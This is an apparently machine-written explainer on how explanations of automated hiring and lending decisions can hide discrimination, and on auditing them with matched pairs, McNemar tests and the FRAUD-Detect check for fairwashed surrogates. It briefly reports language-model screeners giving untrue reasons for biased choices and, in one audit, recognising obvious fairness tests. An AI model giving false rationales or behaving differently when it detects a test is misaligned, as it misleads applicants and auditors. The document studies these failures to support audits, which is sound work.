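# Explanations That Hide Bias in Automated Decisions, and How to Audit Them

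## How automated decisions are explained, and how an explanation can hide discrimination

Employers, banks and public bodies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. Much of this software learns its decision rule from past data, and the rule is often too complex for anyone to read. Computer scientists call such a system a black box. People turned down by a black box want to know why, and some laws require its operator to give them information about how it works. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining black boxes. Most of these methods produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account generated after the decision or by a separate method, rather than read directly from the system's own workings.

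The explanation given for an automated decision can mislead. Hiring software may reject women more often than equally qualified men while every rejection letter gives a respectable reason, such as too little experience. An explanation is a rationalisation if it makes a decision look justified while omitting or disguising a factor that influenced it, whether or not anyone intended this.

### Four explanations for one rejection

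Suppose Ruth, an accountant, applies for a job and the employer's screening software rejects her. She asks why. Depending on the software and the tools available, the employer could give her any of four kinds of explanation.

One kind of explanation is a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the complex one. It might be a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules, such as "reject applicants with less than three years' experience". A surrogate usually covers the whole system, so the employer could send the same rules to everybody. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the system. For example, a surrogate that matches the software on 950 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 95%.

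The employer could instead send a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input (or "feature") contributed to this one decision. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing the scores. Ruth would probably get only a short list of the inputs with the largest scores, such as "years of experience" and "career gap".

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. To find one, an algorithm searches for an imaginary applicant who closely resembles Ruth but whom the software would accept. The difference between the two becomes the explanation: "With three more years of experience, you would have advanced."

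Finally, if the employer screens applications with a language model, the model may produce a written rationale, meaning the reasons it writes out before or with its decision. These include its chain of thought, the intermediate working toward an answer. A written rationale reads much like a recruiter's note, so it is the easiest of the four to take at face value.

Whatever form the explanation takes, Ruth cares about its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what caused the decision. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with fidelity, which is how often a surrogate's decisions match the software's. A surrogate can match the software in nearly every case and still rely on different inputs.

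### Protected attributes, proxies and selection rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids discriminating on, such as sex, race, age or religion. Deleting it from the application form does not always remove its influence, because other inputs may carry the same information. A proxy is a seemingly neutral input, such as a career gap or a language spoken, that stands in for a protected attribute.

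Two numbers describe how unequally a system treats two groups. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. The selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio, is one group's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give an example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit. The parity gap is 23 percentage points and the ratio is 67/90, or 74%.

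That ratio falls below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but expressly exclude age and disability.

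The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, which would leave the statute unchanged. Outside the guidelines, many developers also refer to the ratio when they try to make their models fair.

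A model can approve two groups at equal rates and still treat them differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. This unequal treatment could change the outcome for a similar pair with weaker finances.

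### Why one decision has many explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when a decision function is complicated, there is generally no single true reason for a decision, such as Ruth's rejection, that a good method could find. There is no mathematically unique way to divide a decision among its inputs. Every method has to assume something about what counts as a contribution, and several assumptions are reasonable.

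The difficulty appears even in a system simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the software gives two points for each year of experience, deducts six points for a career gap, and accepts anyone with at least ten points. Ruth has five years of experience and a career gap, so she scores 10 − 6 = 4 and is rejected. She would have reached ten points without the gap, or with the gap and eight years of experience. Both counterfactuals are true, but they would give her quite different ideas of why she was rejected.

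The attribution scores are not fixed either. SHAP compares Ruth with a background group of other people. It replaces some of her inputs with theirs, measures how the output changes, and averages each input's effect over the possible combinations. When the system only adds up points, an input's score is its points per unit multiplied by the difference between Ruth's value and the group's average. Suppose applicants as a whole average six years of experience and 25% have a career gap, while recent hires average nine years and 5% have a gap.

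| Background group | Score for experience | Score for career gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 | −6 × (1 − 0.25) = −4.5 | Career gap |
| Recent hires | 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 | −6 × (1 − 0.05) = −5.7 | Experience |

Both rows are correct, but one explains why Ruth scored below the typical applicant and the other explains why she scored below the people who got the job.

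Real systems have more inputs, which allow more possible explanations for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same person and the same model, trained on a standard income dataset. SHAP gave a large score to the first of twelve inputs, while a method named DiCE ranked the ninth highest. They also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual in a German credit dataset with twenty inputs.

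Running the same explanation method twice can also give different explanations. An exact SHAP calculation goes through 2<sup>d−1</sup> combinations for each of d inputs, or 32,768 per input when there are sixteen, so common versions of the method work from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on one rejected credit applicant, keeping the model and the decision fixed. The first run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main factors, while the second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. They found such instability across several datasets and types of model, even where the model was highly confident in its prediction. Their tests used background samples of 100 people, as the official SHAP tutorials do. Larger samples can make the results more stable but require more computation.

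The model itself is also one of several that would have worked. Researchers use the term "Rashomon effect" when many models perform about equally well on the same data but behave differently. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed in 94% of their predictions, but the SHAP explanations differed for a case on which the two agreed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision from different inputs. It cautions that a difference between two attributions is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the models work differently.

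With so many possible explanations, the one people see depends heavily on how a method chooses it. Developers fit a surrogate model to match the system's decisions as often as possible. A counterfactual algorithm typically looks for a small change that flips the decision. A written rationale has to sound like a sensible reason for the conclusion. None of these aims requires revealing discrimination, so an explanation can meet all the usual criteria and still omit it.

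Bordt and colleagues conclude that, with no correct explanation to compare against, nobody can establish which of two reasonable post-hoc explanations is "more correct". Their argument is persuasive for explanations that divide responsibility for a decision among its inputs, but some other claims about a decision can still be tested. For example, anyone able to resubmit Ruth's application with her career gap removed can find out whether she would have advanced without it.

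### Three ways to hide discrimination

An explanation may omit a factor that the system used. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 300 in each group pass a skills threshold. The software accepts everyone who passes except 30 women whose CVs mention a women's sports club. A surrogate that uses only the skills threshold matches the software's decision on 970 of the 1,000 applications, a fidelity of 97%. Under the surrogate, 60% of each group advances, but the software advances only 54% of the women. All 30 mismatches are women whom the software rejected because of the club. The selection-rate ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.80, so that rule would not flag the discrimination either.

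An explanation may also truthfully name a factor that sounds neutral but is a proxy for a protected trait. Suppose a screener rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts everyone else, and that 40% of women and 10% of men have such a gap. Then 60% of women and 90% of men advance. The parity gap is 30 percentage points, and the selection-rate ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, well under four-fifths. If equal numbers of men and women apply, four out of five rejected applicants are women.

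Every explanation of this screener will give the career gap as the reason. The surrogate is a single rule with a fidelity of 100%. A feature attribution assigns all the weight to the gap. The counterfactual is that the applicant would have advanced without the gap, and a written rationale might add a sentence about recent experience. Better explanation software would not help, since the explanations are already faithful. Changing the applicant's sex on the form would not change the decision, because the screener also rejects men with gaps.

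An explanation of one person's rejection does not show how many women and how many men have a career gap, and the explanation method may be unable to show it. Bordt and colleagues point out that such a method can only work with the inputs in the data. In their example, a medical model has learned from age and blood pressure, and the explanation names age as the cause of an illness that really comes from smoking, which nobody recorded. Similarly, if a screener never receives the applicants' sex, the explanation cannot list sex as a reason. Citing a career gap also does not establish that the rule is justified, which depends on whether a gap helps predict how well a person will do the job.

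The remaining possibility is that someone picked one valid explanation over other valid ones because it looks best. In the points system above, the employer could truthfully tell Ruth that she needed three more years of experience. The letter would then leave out the six-point deduction for career gaps, which disadvantages women more than men. An auditor who checked only whether the statement was accurate would find nothing wrong. The auditor also has to know which other explanations were available and how the employer chose among them.

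### Deliberate, careless and unintended rationalisation

Some rationalisation is deliberate. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A rejected applicant who may want to contest the decision is in an adversarial setting, because the employer writes the explanation and has a reason to prefer one that gives her little to contest. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that misleading surrogate models can be found for unfair systems, and introduced the word "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair system as fair through a misleading explanation.

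Carelessness can have the same result. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations for the same prediction. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. These samples are small and a few years old, but they suggest how a misleading explanation could get into a rejection letter without any intent to deceive, for example when an employer runs SHAP once and copies out the top three factors.

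An explanation method can also rationalise biased decisions without anyone intending it to. Recruiters can sincerely believe the neutral reasons they give for a biased choice, and language models can also produce neutral reasons for biased decisions. For surrogate models, the effect can be calculated. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show that a surrogate will make an unfair system look fairer than it is if the surrogate imitates the system imperfectly and makes its mistakes at the same rates in both groups.

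Let T be the share of accepted applicants whom the surrogate also accepts, and F the share of rejected applicants whom it accepts. If the software accepts a proportion p of a group, the surrogate accepts T × p + F × (1 − p), which equals F + (T − F) × p. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels the first F, so the surrogate's parity gap equals the real gap multiplied by (T − F). This factor is below one unless the surrogate is perfect.

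The career-gap screener has a parity gap of 30 points. An imperfect surrogate for it, with T = 0.95 and F = 0.10, accepts 86.5% of men and 61% of women. This shrinks the gap to 25.5 points, although nobody intended this and the error rates are the same for both sexes. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot infer fairwashing merely because a surrogate looks fairer than the system it explains. Honest imitation also makes a surrogate look fairer, as do other ordinary choices in building it.

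## Testing whether the decisions themselves discriminate

An auditor cannot tell what an explanation leaves out without knowing what influenced the decision. If Ruth's rejection letter mentions only her lack of experience, nobody can tell from the letter whether her sex mattered too. The auditor has to test the screening software first, then compare the results with the letter.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare résumés that had the same job qualifications but different signals of race or gender, and allowed the models to decline to choose. Some models chose anyway and gave untrue reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. The researchers could tell this was false because they had built both résumés, but a recruiter who saw only the winning one would have had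 no reason to doubt it.

### Selection rates and matched pairs

An auditor can test for discrimination by comparing selection rates among real applicants. The auditor counts how many men and women applied and how many of each advanced, then calculates the parity gap or the selection-rate ratio. New York City's audit law for hiring software relies on this kind of comparison. Because this test uses the applications the software actually judged, it includes the effects of any proxies in them. For example, it would catch the screener that rejects everyone with a career gap.

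An auditor cannot tell from a gap in selection rates alone what caused it. If software selects men at a higher rate than women, the men may have had more experience, or the software may have marked down women with the same experience. Equal rates do not rule out discrimination either, since the software could penalise women in a pool where the women are better qualified. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex or race, which many applications do not state.

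The alternative is a correspondence audit, which uses invented applicants. The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for one attribute, often a name that suggests a particular sex or ethnic group. Social scientists have long tested human employers this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

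Auditors can do the same with software on a large scale. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of candidates, one Black and one white, for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The method also works before any real person has applied. By contrast, existing fairness toolkits assume a real deployed population and do not generate test applications, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

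If the software reliably treats the two applications differently, the attribute must be the cause, because nothing else varies. But a matched pair tests only the attribute the auditor changes. To examine the career-gap screener, the auditor would need pairs that differ in the gap rather than in the applicant's sex, and would then need to find out how many real women and men have career gaps.

Matched pairs are better than the four-fifths rule at exposing a penalty that affects few people. The software that turned women down over a women's sports club would pass the four-fifths rule, but an auditor who resubmitted one of those CVs without the club would see it accepted.

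### Tracing how sex affects a score

Neither design separates the different ways sex or race can affect a score. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate them using 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. They generated the résumés from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with sex, race and age roughly as they do in real life. AI models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability.

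Yu and colleagues used a causal model to split the total effect of sex on the score into three additive parts: a direct effect, an effect through qualifications (education and experience) and an effect through proxies (name and address). The direct effect is how much the score would change on average if an applicant's sex changed but their qualifications and proxies stayed the same.

Suppose the direct effect gives men three extra points and the proxies give them one more, but women gain four points from better qualifications. The total effect is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so an auditor comparing average scores would find no gap. Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In six of them, direct and indirect effects cancelled out. In another six, the effect ran only through qualifications, and an American employer may be able to defend such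 an effect if the qualifications are relevant to the job.

They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé neither stated the protected attribute nor included a photograph. Since the models' only input was the résumé, they must have inferred sex or race from other details in it. An explanation that listed only education and experience would be incomplete in those cases.

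The method depends on deciding which inputs are legitimate qualifications, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a career gap should count. Yu and colleagues also have not yet tested whether the method recovers a bias they planted themselves. For now, its results are better for deciding where to look for discrimination than for proving how much there is.

### Counting flipped pairs

A flipped pair is a matched pair whose two applications receive different decisions. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 matched pairs in which the two applications differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name. The software makes the same decision on both applications in 910 pairs. In the 90 flipped pairs, it advances only the man 60 times and only the woman 30 times. The net shift is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in men's favour.

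McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a result. It ignores the 910 pairs with matching decisions. If the name made no difference, each flipped pair would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

The auditor compares this number with a standard reference curve, the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and gets a p-value of about 0.002. This means that if names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two audits out of 1,000.

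The formula is an approximation, and with few flips the choice between versions of the test can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with seven flips one way and one the other. The formula gives p = 0.034, below the usual 5% threshold, while the traditional exact test gives 0.070. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which gives less weight to the probability of the exact split observed. It gives 0.039 here, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they checked.

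The direction of the flips matters because language models can give different answers to the same application. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases through a model ten times each without changing anything. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. At 8.7%, an auditor who sent 1,000 pairs to a fair system would still see about 87 flips. The example above had 90, so the evidence of discrimination is the 60–30 split between directions rather than the total.

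A little algebra shows how poor a guide the total number of flips is. Suppose the software accepts the man's application with probability m and the woman's with probability w. The chance of a flip is:

m(1 − w) + w(1 − m) = m(1 − m) + w(1 − w) + (m − w)²

Only the (m − w)² part of the flip rate comes from the difference in treatment, and the rest is randomness. If the name shifts the probability by 3 percentage points, it adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the flip rate, which is less than one extra flip in 1,000 pairs.

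McNemar's test can also miss discrimination that runs in both directions. If the software favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, the flips may cancel out, so an auditor should test each kind of job separately.

Turning down a model's randomness setting may not make its answers consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this eliminated disagreement between answers in three of the four models they ran on their own computer. The answers of a model hosted by an outside company still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. If the employer leaves the randomness on, an audit that turns it off also tests a different system from the one that judges applicants.

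An audit with too few pairs can easily miss a real effect. The online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula published by R. J. Connor in 1987. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold, the number of pairs needed is:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²)]² / s²

Here d is the share of pairs that flip and s is the net shift. With d = 0.09 and s = 0.03, as in the example, the auditor needs about 780 pairs. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 7,100 pairs. If the software were noisier and 24% of pairs flipped, the auditor would need about 2,100 to detect the 3-point shift. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Submitting one pair of CVs 780 times would only show how the software treats that pair, not applicants in general.

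### An audit of five models

Published audits conflict on which applicants language models favour. The format of the question might explain some of the conflict. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

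They took 12 applicant profiles in each area and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They then sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, plus Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

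Some sets were obvious tests, with one profile repeated under names from four groups. Others mixed stronger and weaker profiles to disguise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names in these mixed sets so that every group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three areas and three formats. If 36 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>36</sup>, or 84%. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which applies stricter thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal from the aid benchmark did not appear. In hiring, Black applicants did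 receive ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid benchmark.

A null result means little if the audit could not have detected discrimination. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

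The audit is good evidence against large name effects on hiring decisions in these models. The models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. An average shift of three points would have been obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran also ruled out effects as large as the aid benchmark's for ratings in all three areas and for rankings in hiring. To do so for the hiring rankings, they added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the first results. An effect of that size remains possible for rankings in lending and triage.

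Any of these tests may have missed smaller effects, or discrimination that the names did not trigger. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million requests for advice. Names produced little average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. Sometimes even the direction of the difference depended on the cue.

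Keita and colleagues also found a gap using a broader set of cues. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each of five models, most of them older than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. When the descriptive words were the same, only some models still gave men higher estimates. This is compatible with the null result on shortlisting, since a model could shortlist men and women equally often and still suggest lower pay for women.

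A paper's null results can be much firmer for some outcomes than for others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found no difference that survived correction among 1,386 comparisons in the larger of its two studies. It could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but its smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

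### When the test format creates the result

Vohra and Ravikiran found that an applicant's position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not sufficient to establish that the position effect is larger.

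The models also appeared to recognise the obvious tests. When the researchers showed them the earlier requests in a separate session and asked what each was for, the models described 89% of the obvious sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They also ranked all four applicants equally in every obvious set.

The models gave equal ranks just as consistently when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and labelled 89% of those sets fairness tests too. The equal ranks may therefore reflect identical qualifications rather than a concealed preference. Either way, the obvious sets could not reveal any preference, so the study's conclusions about ranking rest on the disguised sets.

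The researchers nearly produced a false finding. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to fall behind by 0.32 points. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, and when they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, September 2026) shows how the answer format can produce what looks like severe discrimination. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and turned them into 620 versions. Most versions had a section on community work and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. None included a name, and all listed English as the only language. The nine models tested still inferred the intended background about 76% of the time overall. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

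Chen and Xiao then asked the models to choose between pairs of résumés. When they forbade ties, comparisons with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, the apparent disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs.

Forcing a choice can turn a trivial preference into a large ratio. Suppose software rates the applicants in each of 100 pairs as equal but, when forced to choose, picks the Anglo applicant in 72 of them. The ratio of minority to Anglo selections is 28/72, or 0.39. In Chen and Xiao's tests, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with the extra section to those without it, most often when the section suggested no ethnic background. When the models scored résumés individually, any common difference between minority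 and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is reasonable if the question is whether the models consider minority applicants less suitable. But an employer with one interview slot may not allow ties. If its software breaks ties in a way that disadvantages one group, applicants in that group lose interviews. An auditor should therefore test the format the employer uses, and use other formats to find the source of any gap.

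### What to check in an audit

Anyone relying on an audit of decisions should check for the following:

- The auditor tried several formats, such as individual scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and reported the results with and without ties.
- The auditor submitted each comparison in both orders. If the software picks whoever comes first, swapping the two applicants will reverse its choice.
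- The auditor planted a difference that the software ought to detect. Castleman and colleagues did this by removing required qualifications from some résumés and adding preferred ones to others. When two résumés differed by one qualification, the small model Llama 3.1 8B picked the better candidate only about two-thirds of the time. If software overlooks qualifications, its failure to react to a name is weak evidence of fairness.
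- The auditor reported every comparison, including those that found nothing, and corrected for their number. Otherwise a vendor could publish the one favourable result out of 36, or a critic the one unfavourable result.
- The applications and instructions resembled those in actual use, including details about the company, because realistic context can bring out bias that a bare prompt does not. Young and Matthews also recommend using several names per group and testing every configuration that an organisation deploys. In their study, the share of responses giving the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

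## Checking a simplified model offered as the explanation

After measuring how the software treats each group, an auditor can compare the explanation with those results. A surrogate model is the easiest kind of explanation to compare because it makes its own decisions. The auditor can run the same applications through the surrogate and the software and see where the decisions differ.

To build a surrogate, a developer runs a set of applications through the software, records each decision, and trains a simple model to predict those decisions. The model might be a small decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The training data include the software's decisions but not which applicants would have done the job well. The developer also has to limit the surrogate's size to keep it readable, so it usually can't match the software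 perfectly.

The usual check on a surrogate model is its fidelity, or how closely its outputs match those of the original model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that make this comparison. High fidelity shows that a surrogate imitates the original well on average, but not which applicants it gets wrong.

### Two surrogates with almost the same fidelity

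Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software accepts 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The parity gap is 20 percentage points.

An even-handed surrogate matches the software's decisions for 90% of the people the software accepted and 90% of those it rejected, in both groups. It accepts 54 + 4 = 58 men and 36 + 6 = 42 women. Its fidelity is 90%, and the gap between its acceptance rates for men and women is 16 points.

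A misleading surrogate accepts 51 of the 60 men the software accepted and 1 of the 40 it rejected, for a total of 52. It accepts 39 of the 40 women the software accepted and 11 of the 60 it rejected, for a total of 50. Its fidelity is 89%, only one point lower, but its acceptance rates for men and women differ by just 2 points. Anyone who read only this surrogate would think the software treated men and women almost equally.

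The table shows how often the misleading surrogate agrees with the software.

| Software's decision | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 51 of 60 (85%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Rejected | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 49 of 60 (82%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| All applicants | 90 of 100 (90%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |

The problem appears only when the auditor splits the applicants by both sex and decision. The surrogate's mistakes about men are nearly all rejections of men whom the software accepted, and its mistakes about women are nearly all acceptances of women whom the software rejected. Calculating fidelity separately for men and women doesn't reveal this pattern, because the figures are similar, at 90% and 88%. Calculating it separately for acceptances and rejections, as some researchers do when one outcome is rare, gives the same two figures.

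*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a theorem that gives a quick way to calculate how much the surrogate's gap between men and women differs from the software's. The auditor counts each mistaken acceptance by the surrogate as +1 and each mistaken rejection as −1, then averages over each group. The men's average is (1 − 9)/100, or −8 points, and the women's is (11 − 1)/100, or +10 points. The men's average minus the women's is −18 points, which equals the surrogate's gap minus the software's (2 − 20).

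### How much an honest surrogate shrinks the gap

The even-handed surrogate also understates the gap, by 4 points. By Shamsabadi and colleagues' formula, when the surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups, its gap is the software's gap multiplied by (T − F). T is the share of the software's acceptances that the surrogate also accepts, and F is the share of the software's rejections that it accepts. Here that is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points. A less accurate surrogate, with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, would show a gap of only 12 points.

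If the rates differ between the groups, the formula gains two more terms. With m for men, w for women and p for the share of a group that the software accepts:

surrogate's gap = (T<sub>w</sub> − F<sub>w</sub>) × software's gap + (T<sub>m</sub> − T<sub>w</sub>) × p<sub>m</sub> + (F<sub>m</sub> − F<sub>w</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>m</sub>)

For the misleading surrogate, this comes to 15.8 − 7.5 − 6.3 = 2 points. Ordinary imperfection accounts for about 4 of the 18 missing points. The other 14 are missing because the surrogate makes different mistakes about men and women. (Starting from the men's rates instead changes the split slightly.)

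Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the system itself is unfair. This holds for imperfect surrogates with equal error rates across groups, but not for every surrogate, because uneven errors can also widen the surrogate's gap between groups until it matches the system's true gap.

An auditor should therefore never use a surrogate's gap to measure the software's fairness. Anyone who has the software's decisions and knows each applicant's sex can calculate the real gap directly. Comparing the surrogate with the software instead shows whether the explanation misleads more than its ordinary imperfections would predict.

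### The FRAUD-Detect test

Shamsabadi and colleagues turned their analysis into a test called FRAUD-Detect. It requires no access to the software, only a set of its past decisions and the ability to run the surrogate. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Collect applications from two groups, together with the decisions the software made on them.
2. Run the same applications through the surrogate.
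3. Calculate four rates for each group: T, F and their complements, 1 − F and 1 − T.
4. Measure how far one group's four rates are from the other's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To do this, multiply each of the first group's rates by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the second group's rate, and add up the results.
5. Flag the surrogate as fairwashed if the total exceeds a chosen threshold.

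The even-handed surrogate has identical rates for men and women. Every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the score. For the misleading surrogate, with men as the first group, the calculation is:

0.85 ln(0.85/0.975) + 0.025 ln(0.025/0.183) + 0.975 ln(0.975/0.817) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.025) ≈ 0.275

The last term contributes most. Among the people the software accepted, the surrogate rejects 15% of the men but only 2.5% of the women. The auditor would flag this surrogate at a threshold of 0.2.

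Some details of the calculation can change the verdict. The divergence is not symmetrical, so making women the first group raises the score to 0.310. The four rates also add up to 2, and a program that first rescales them to add up to 1 will halve the original score to 0.138, which is below the threshold. The auditor has to calculate the score the same way as whoever set the threshold.

A rate of zero can also make the score infinite. One example is the software that rejected 30 qualified women because their CVs mentioned a women's sports club, paired with the surrogate that used only the skills threshold. The surrogate accepts 30 of the 230 women whom the software rejected, but none of the 200 men. With men as the first group, the score is 0.14. With women first, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. This also happened in some of Shamsabadi and colleagues' own runs.

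### How well the test worked

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on three datasets common in fairness research. The protected attribute was sex in Adult Income, which contains American census records; age in Bank Marketing, which covers customers of a Portuguese bank; and race in COMPAS, which covers about 6,000 offenders in Florida. On each dataset they trained four kinds of black box: neural networks, random forests and two other methods that combine many simple models (AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees). They explained each black box with a logistic regression and with a decision tree, and repeated everything with ten random splits of the data.

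Scores generally rose as the surrogates hid more of the unfairness. For a random forest trained on COMPAS, halving the gap shown by the decision tree quadrupled the score.

They also looked for the smallest gap that a surrogate could show without being flagged. One COMPAS system had a parity gap of 0.214 between Black and white people. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107, half the system's actual gap.

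### Choosing a threshold and interpreting the score

No single threshold suits every dataset. On COMPAS, the average score was between 0.10 and 0.17 for mildly fairwashed surrogates and between 0.16 and 0.26 for heavily fairwashed ones. Individual runs varied enough that the two sets of scores overlapped. On Bank Marketing, the averages were 0.03 to 0.05 for mild fairwashing and 0.03 to 0.06 for heavy fairwashing. A threshold of 0.1 would be strict for COMPAS but would rarely flag anything on Bank Marketing, where the black boxes had smaller gaps.

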